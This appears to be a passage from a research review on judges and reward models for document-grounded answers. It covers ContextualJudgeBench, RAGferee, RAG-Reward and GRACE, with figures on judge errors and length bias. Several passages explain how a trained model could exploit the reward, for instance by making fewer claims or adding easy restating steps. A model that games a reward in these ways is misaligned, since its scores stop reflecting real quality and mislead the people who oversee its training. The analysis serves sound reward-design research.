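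*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) gives a similar support score a weight of 0.6 and citation structure a weight of 0.4. If both scores run from 0 to 1, a report with well-formed citations that support nothing would still earn 0.4. The judge is also lenient, since it can rate a statement as fully supported if the source backs most of it, and as partially supported if the source contradicts a small part. An otherwise accurate sentence with a wrong date might therefore lose only part of the reward, whereas Binary RAR would give the whole answer zero.

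Rewarding citations can also change how an agent searches. In examples from *Chaining the Evidence* (2026), an agent trained only on final answers tended to work from the last few clues in a question and guess the rest. An agent whose reward also depended on its citations kept searching until it had confirmed every condition. These examples were selected, so they do not show how often the behavior changed.

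The existence check is simple for these agents because the software keeps a copy of everything they retrieve. For references from memory, the judge would first have to find the paper in a database and then obtain enough of its text to check the claim. The two-step audit in *OpenBioRQ* could be used to reward these references, giving credit only to those that pass both steps. But a judge that reads only abstracts would penalize a model for correctly recalling a detail from the body of a paper, and could push it toward claims that appear in abstracts.

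## Tests of the judges that score answers against a document

A judge that checks an answer against a document can reject a supported claim (a false negative) or accept an unsupported one (a false positive).

### How errors on single claims add up

Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 3% of supported claims, and its errors are independent. If the reward requires the judge to accept every claim, an answer with n claims, all supported, passes with probability 0.97^n.

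| Claims in a perfect answer | Chance that the reward fails it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 46% |
| 40 | 70% |

Shorter answers therefore score better on average, even though every answer in the table is entirely true. The judge's real error rate can be much higher than 3%, and the audit of VeriScore described earlier implied about 35%. If errors cluster, for example because the judge misreads a document and rejects several claims at once, fewer entirely true answers fail than the formula predicts.

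Suppose a judge accepts 97% of supported claims and 20% of unsupported ones, and an answer passes only if the judge accepts every claim. An answer with ten supported claims passes with probability 0.97^10, or about 74%. If one of the ten is invented, the probability falls to 0.2 × 0.97^9, or about 15%. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) evaluates a judge by the share of good answers it accepts minus the share of bad ones it accepts, which here is 59 percentage points. With twenty claims instead of ten, the difference falls to 43 points. Errors mostly slow training down when the difference is positive, but when it is zero or negative, more training leaves the model no better or makes it worse. For the same difference, accepting bad answers often does more damage than rejecting good ones.

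A positive difference does not remove the bias toward short answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic rewards, notes that a model can learn to trigger or avoid a systematic error but not a random one. In this example, the errors are random for each claim, but the model controls the number of claims, so it can learn to avoid rejection by making fewer claims.

Judges that score reasoning can have false alarm rates as high as those in the table. In *C2-Faith* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.1 reported a fault in 29.6% of the reasoning chains that the researchers had left unaltered, while another judge did so in 10.4%. DeepSeek-V3.1 also detected the largest share of altered chains, 94.7%, so a test with only faulty chains would have ranked it first.

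### ContextualJudgeBench

Xu, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Does Context Matter?*, introduced ContextualJudgeBench, a test of 2,000 answer pairs from the software company Salesforce. The judge receives a request, a context and two answers, and must choose the better answer by applying four criteria in order:

1. If one answer abstains and the other doesn't, the abstention wins only if the context lacks the answer.
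2. If neither abstains, the answer that is more faithful to the context wins.
3. If they are equally faithful, the more complete answer wins.
4. If they are equally complete, the more concise answer wins.

In one pair, both answers say that the Minnesota Timberwolves had the first pick in the 2015 basketball draft. One adds that the Los Angeles Lakers' second pick gave them the first pick in 2018. The context doesn't support this, so the other answer wins on the second criterion.

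For the summarization pairs, the researchers used existing human ratings to select two summaries that differed clearly on one criterion. They built some of the question-answering pairs in the same way. For the rest, a language model wrote the worse answer by abstaining when the context was sufficient, inventing an answer when it wasn't, omitting some points while expanding others, or padding a good answer with quotations.

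Judges often favour an answer because of its position, so each judge compared every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. A choice counts as correct only if the judge picks the better answer both times, which random guessing would achieve 25% of the time. The table shows the percentage correct for three of the 20 models tested. SFRJudge-70B was trained specifically to judge.

| Category | o1 | SFRJudge-70B | GPT-4o |
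|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention, context sufficient | 96.0 | 87.6 | 64.0 |
| Abstention, context insufficient | 48.4 | 32.4 | 52.0 |
| Faithfulness, questions | 84.4 | 60.8 | 68.0 |
| Faithfulness, summaries | 59.2 | 54.8 | 50.8 |
| Completeness, questions | 48.4 | 40.8 | 39.6 |
| Completeness, summaries | 63.7 | 53.4 | 56.2 |
| Conciseness, questions | 15.3 | 44.7 | 12.9 |
| Conciseness, summaries | 27.0 | 36.1 | 22.5 |
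| All | 55.3 | 51.4 | 45.8 |

OpenAI's o1 had the highest overall score. It nearly always rejected an unnecessary abstention, but chose a necessary one less than half the time. Skywork-70B, a specialized judge, chose the necessary abstention in only 11% of pairs, well below chance, so it systematically preferred invented answers. The low scores for conciseness also reflect a bias toward longer answers. In that category's question-answering pairs, the worse answers averaged 281 tokens and the better ones 116, and most judges preferred the longer ones.

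Judges sometimes made the correct choice for the wrong reason. Accuracy fell by about 20 points on average when GPT-4o read the explanations from six judges and counted only choices made for the right reason. The errors were mostly on completeness and conciseness. Majority votes among three judges, or among ten attempts by one judge, rarely helped.

Accuracy generally fell as the context or the answers became longer. The contexts averaged about 1,000 tokens, while the grounded training texts in the Peking University and Xiaomi study had roughly 8,000 to 20,000.

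A program designed to check whether a document supports an answer can do better on faithfulness but still fail on abstention. MiniCheck, which checked CANOE's long answers, scored the more faithful answer higher in 83% of the question-answering pairs and 70% of the summary pairs. But when the context was insufficient, it scored the abstention higher only 20% of the time. It scores each answer separately, so the order of the answers doesn't matter, and random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

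### RAGferee: a small reward model for document-based answers

Coman, Sorodoc and colleagues (2025), in *RAGferee*, trained judges for answers based on retrieved documents. These are reward models, which read the question, the documents and one answer, and output a score instead of a written verdict. They learn from pairs in which one answer is better. If the better answer scores s₁ and the other s₂, the model's estimated probability that the first is better is

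1 / (1 + exp(−(s₁ − s₂)))

A lead of 2 points gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores to raise this probability for the better answer in each pair.

The pairs came from MS MARCO, a set of search queries with ten short passages each and labels for the passages that contribute to the answer. The researchers looked for the full web documents behind the passages. If they couldn't find the document for a contributing passage, they treated the query as unanswerable. The remaining documents were often relevant but lacked key information, which made these cases harder than queries with no useful results. Some of these queries may still be answerable, because another contributing document could contain the answer.

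Models from several families answered each query, and DeepSeek-V3 labelled the answers. For an answerable query, the preferred answer was relevant and supported, and the rejected one was irrelevant or unsupported. For an unanswerable query, the preferred answer abstained and the rejected one did not. The researchers balanced how often each model's answers were preferred and rejected, so that the reward model couldn't simply learn to recognize a favoured model's style. They used 4,000 pairs for training, about a tenth from unanswerable queries.

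The table compares the largest RAGferee model with the best general reward model tested, which was trained on 80,000 pairs. Random guessing would score 50% for both.

| Category of ContextualJudgeBench | Gemma-2-Skywork, 27B | RAGferee, 24B |
|---|---|---|
| Abstention, context sufficient | 88.8 | 92.4 |
| Abstention, context insufficient | 23.2 | 81.6 |
| Faithfulness, questions | 76.8 | 87.2 |
| Faithfulness, summaries | 61.2 | 75.6 |
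| Completeness, questions | 64.4 | 65.6 |
| Completeness, summaries | 69.7 | 65.3 |
| Conciseness, questions | 43.5 | 76.5 |
| Conciseness, summaries | 49.6 | 57.0 |
| All | 59.7 | 75.2 |

A general reward model trained on 2.4 million pairs scored only 57.0% overall. When the context lacked the answer, it scored the invented answer higher in 77% of pairs, so using it as a reward would encourage answers without evidence. RAGferee's training data included this kind of case, while the general model's data probably contained few examples. About three quarters of RAGferee's overall gain comes from two categories, abstention with insufficient context and conciseness on questions.

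The improvement depended on the documents. When Coman and colleagues trained the 24-billion-parameter model on the same kind of pairs without documents, its overall accuracy was 56.9%.

The paper also claims that RAGferee outperforms much larger judges that write out verdicts, but those judges got credit for a pair of answers only if they chose correctly in both orders. A fairer comparison uses a judge's average accuracy over the two orders, which is halfway between the share of pairs it gets right both times and the share it gets right at least once. For o1, these shares are 55.3% and 68.3%, so its average is 61.8%, still 13 points below RAGferee.

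### Length bias in legal reward models

*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, September 2026) tested 14 newer open models and several specialist reward models on ContextualJudgeBench. Before further training, the models scored only slightly above chance. However, the ordinary language models scored each answer by the probability that they would have produced it, rather than by writing a verdict.

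This probability is the product of the token probabilities, so it favours short answers. A 10-token answer with a probability of 0.5 per token scores about 0.001, while a 50-token answer with 0.8 per token scores about 0.00001. Judges that write verdicts tend to favour long answers instead.

The researchers also made a legal test from 100 questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. Each context had ten passages, and half of the contexts lacked the supporting one. Ministral-8B chose the better answer 59.3% of the time before training and 66.0% after training on pairs from ContextualJudgeBench and the legal set. When the researchers rewrote abstentions and rejected answers in the legal pairs to be closer in length to good answers, accuracy rose to 84.9%. They did not test whether using the improved judge as a reward in training would improve a model's answers.

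### Using a document-based reward model to train another model

In *RAG-Reward* (January 2025), Zhang, Song and colleagues trained answering models with a reward model for document-based tasks. They used 35,000 pairs, with answers from twelve models, covering three tasks: answering questions from web passages, describing restaurants from structured data and summarizing news articles.

OpenAI's o3-mini compared each pair on unsupported content, coverage of the request, verbosity and, in the question-answering task, attribution. It then chose a winner, with instructions to give the first two criteria more weight. The reward can therefore favour an answer that cites its sources, but it has no separate criterion for abstention.

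The resulting 8-billion-parameter reward model agreed with o3-mini on 84.3% of test pairs, compared with 75.9% for the best existing reward model. People agreed with o3-mini on 81% of a sample of 300 pairs. If the reward model's disagreements with o3-mini were independent of people's, the reward model would agree with people about 71% of the time.

The researchers sampled 16 answers to each prompt and trained the answering models to imitate the one with the highest reward. They did one round of this, without GRPO or PPO. The table shows how often, in percent, each evaluator preferred the trained Mistral-7B's answer to the original model's.

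| Evaluator | Questions | Restaurants | Summaries | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 64.2 | 77.8 | 65.6 | 69.2 |
| o3-mini | 61.2 | 80.2 | 63.8 | 68.4 |
| People | 62.0 | 70.0 | 66.0 | 66.0 |

The human average is clearly above 50%, but with 50 human comparisons per task, the results for single tasks are uncertain. A smaller Llama model improved by a similar amount, as measured by the reward model and o3-mini.

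The three evaluators' close agreement suggests that the model did not gain its reward mainly by exploiting the judge's mistakes. But one round of selection gives a model far less opportunity to exploit them than thousands of GRPO updates would. The win rates also combine all the criteria, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from fewer unsupported claims.

### Rewarding each faithful reasoning step

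*GRACE: Step-Level Benchmark for Faithful Reasoning over Context* (Pham, Le and Luu, June 2026) provides a set of reasoning steps labelled as faithful or unfaithful. This benchmark is separate from the GRACE training method described earlier, which rewards quoting evidence and recognizing when it is missing.

A step in a model's reasoning is faithful if the supplied text supports or logically implies each of its claims. One unfaithful step changes a passage's claim that "almost all advances in genetic research" raise ethical dilemmas into a claim about every advance. Another gives the Russians as the winners of the Battle of Borodino, although the text states that the French won.

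Ten models produced about 160,000 chains of reasoning on questions that required combining facts from several passages or making logical deductions. Three language models judged the steps. The researchers built a training set of 6,915 chains, mostly from cases where these judges agreed. For the test set, they chose 437 chains on which the judges disagreed, which makes the test harder than a random sample would be. People labelled all 2,044 steps in those chains.

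Almost half of the test chains with an unfaithful step still reached the right answer. In one, the model had to find the main airport serving the place where a footballer's team is based. The passages did not give the team's location, so the model supplied it from memory and correctly answered Stockholm Arlanda.

Recent judges detected such errors better than smaller ones, but not reliably. On a measure that combines precision and recall, Gemini-3.1-Pro scored 81.5 out of 100, GPT-5.4 scored 78.5 and Gemma-4-31B scored 77.5. Listing the possible error types in the prompt raised Gemma's score from 68.8 to 77.5. Training on the labelled steps raised Qwen3-8B's score from 49.6 to 71.2.

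Pham, Le and Luu then trained Qwen3-4B on these labels and used it as a judge in GRPO. The reward was

reward = format + answer + share of faithful steps

The format term is 0 for a valid response and −1 otherwise. The answer term, from 0 to 1, measures word overlap with the stored answer. A fully correct answer with half of its steps faithful therefore earns 1.5, and a completely wrong answer with only faithful steps earns 1. Abstaining earns 0 on the answer term, so the reward doesn't favour it over a guess whose steps are equally faithful. The reward doesn't require citations.

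In the table, the answer scores measure word overlap, and the last two columns give the percentage of faithful steps according to two judges.

| Qwen3 model | Reward | Deduction answers | Multi-passage answers | Faithful steps (Qwen judge) | Faithful steps (Gemma judge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | Before training | 50.7 | 17.7 | 67.7 | 68.2 |
| 1.7B | Answer only | 53.5 | 39.1 | 63.6 | 64.8 |
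| 1.7B | Answer and steps | 56.0 | 40.1 | 74.6 | 74.1 |
| 4B | Before training | 69.5 | 49.1 | 77.3 | 74.3 |
| 4B | Answer only | 70.2 | 53.8 | 77.7 | 75.6 |
| 4B | Answer and steps | 72.3 | 55.2 | 78.7 | 76.2 |
| 8B | Before training | 69.7 | 53.2 | 78.3 | 78.4 |
| 8B | Answer only | 73.5 | 60.2 | 76.1 | 77.5 |
| 8B | Answer and steps | 73.9 | 63.5 | 79.1 | 79.8 |

Rewarding the answer alone improved the answers of the smallest and largest models but made their reasoning less faithful. Adding the step reward reversed this loss of faithfulness and improved the answers a little further. The gain in faithfulness was large only for the smallest model.

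Even that gain may be partly an artefact of the judges. The Qwen judge in the table and another Gemma model helped label the training steps, so the reward was trained on labels from judges closely related to the evaluators. Also, because the step term is a share, a model can raise it by adding easy steps that restate the passages.

In *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?* (2026), a judge checks whether the reasoning follows the model's plan, agrees with the cited sources and leads to the answer, and whether the cited text supports the key claims. The average of these four checks becomes part of the reward.

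### Results that change with the judge

A more capable judge can give very different verdicts on the same answers. In November 2026, *When the Knowledge Runs Out* tested how models answer questions that a document covers only in part. Replacing Claude Haiku 4.5 with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge raised the measured rate of added claims from 0.25 to 0.56 in Haiku's own answers and from 0.26 to 0.41 in a Llama model's answers. The increase may be larger for Haiku because it judged its own answers leniently, but differences in how the two models write could also explain it.

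The study found a barely statistically significant difference between the two models when Haiku judged the answers, but the difference disappeared when Sonnet judged them.

The study also tried RAGAS, a widely used automatic measure of faithfulness, on twenty answers the author had labelled by hand. RAGAS scored every answer below full marks, including the five the author considered free of unsupported claims. An all-or-nothing reward based on those scores would have failed all twenty.
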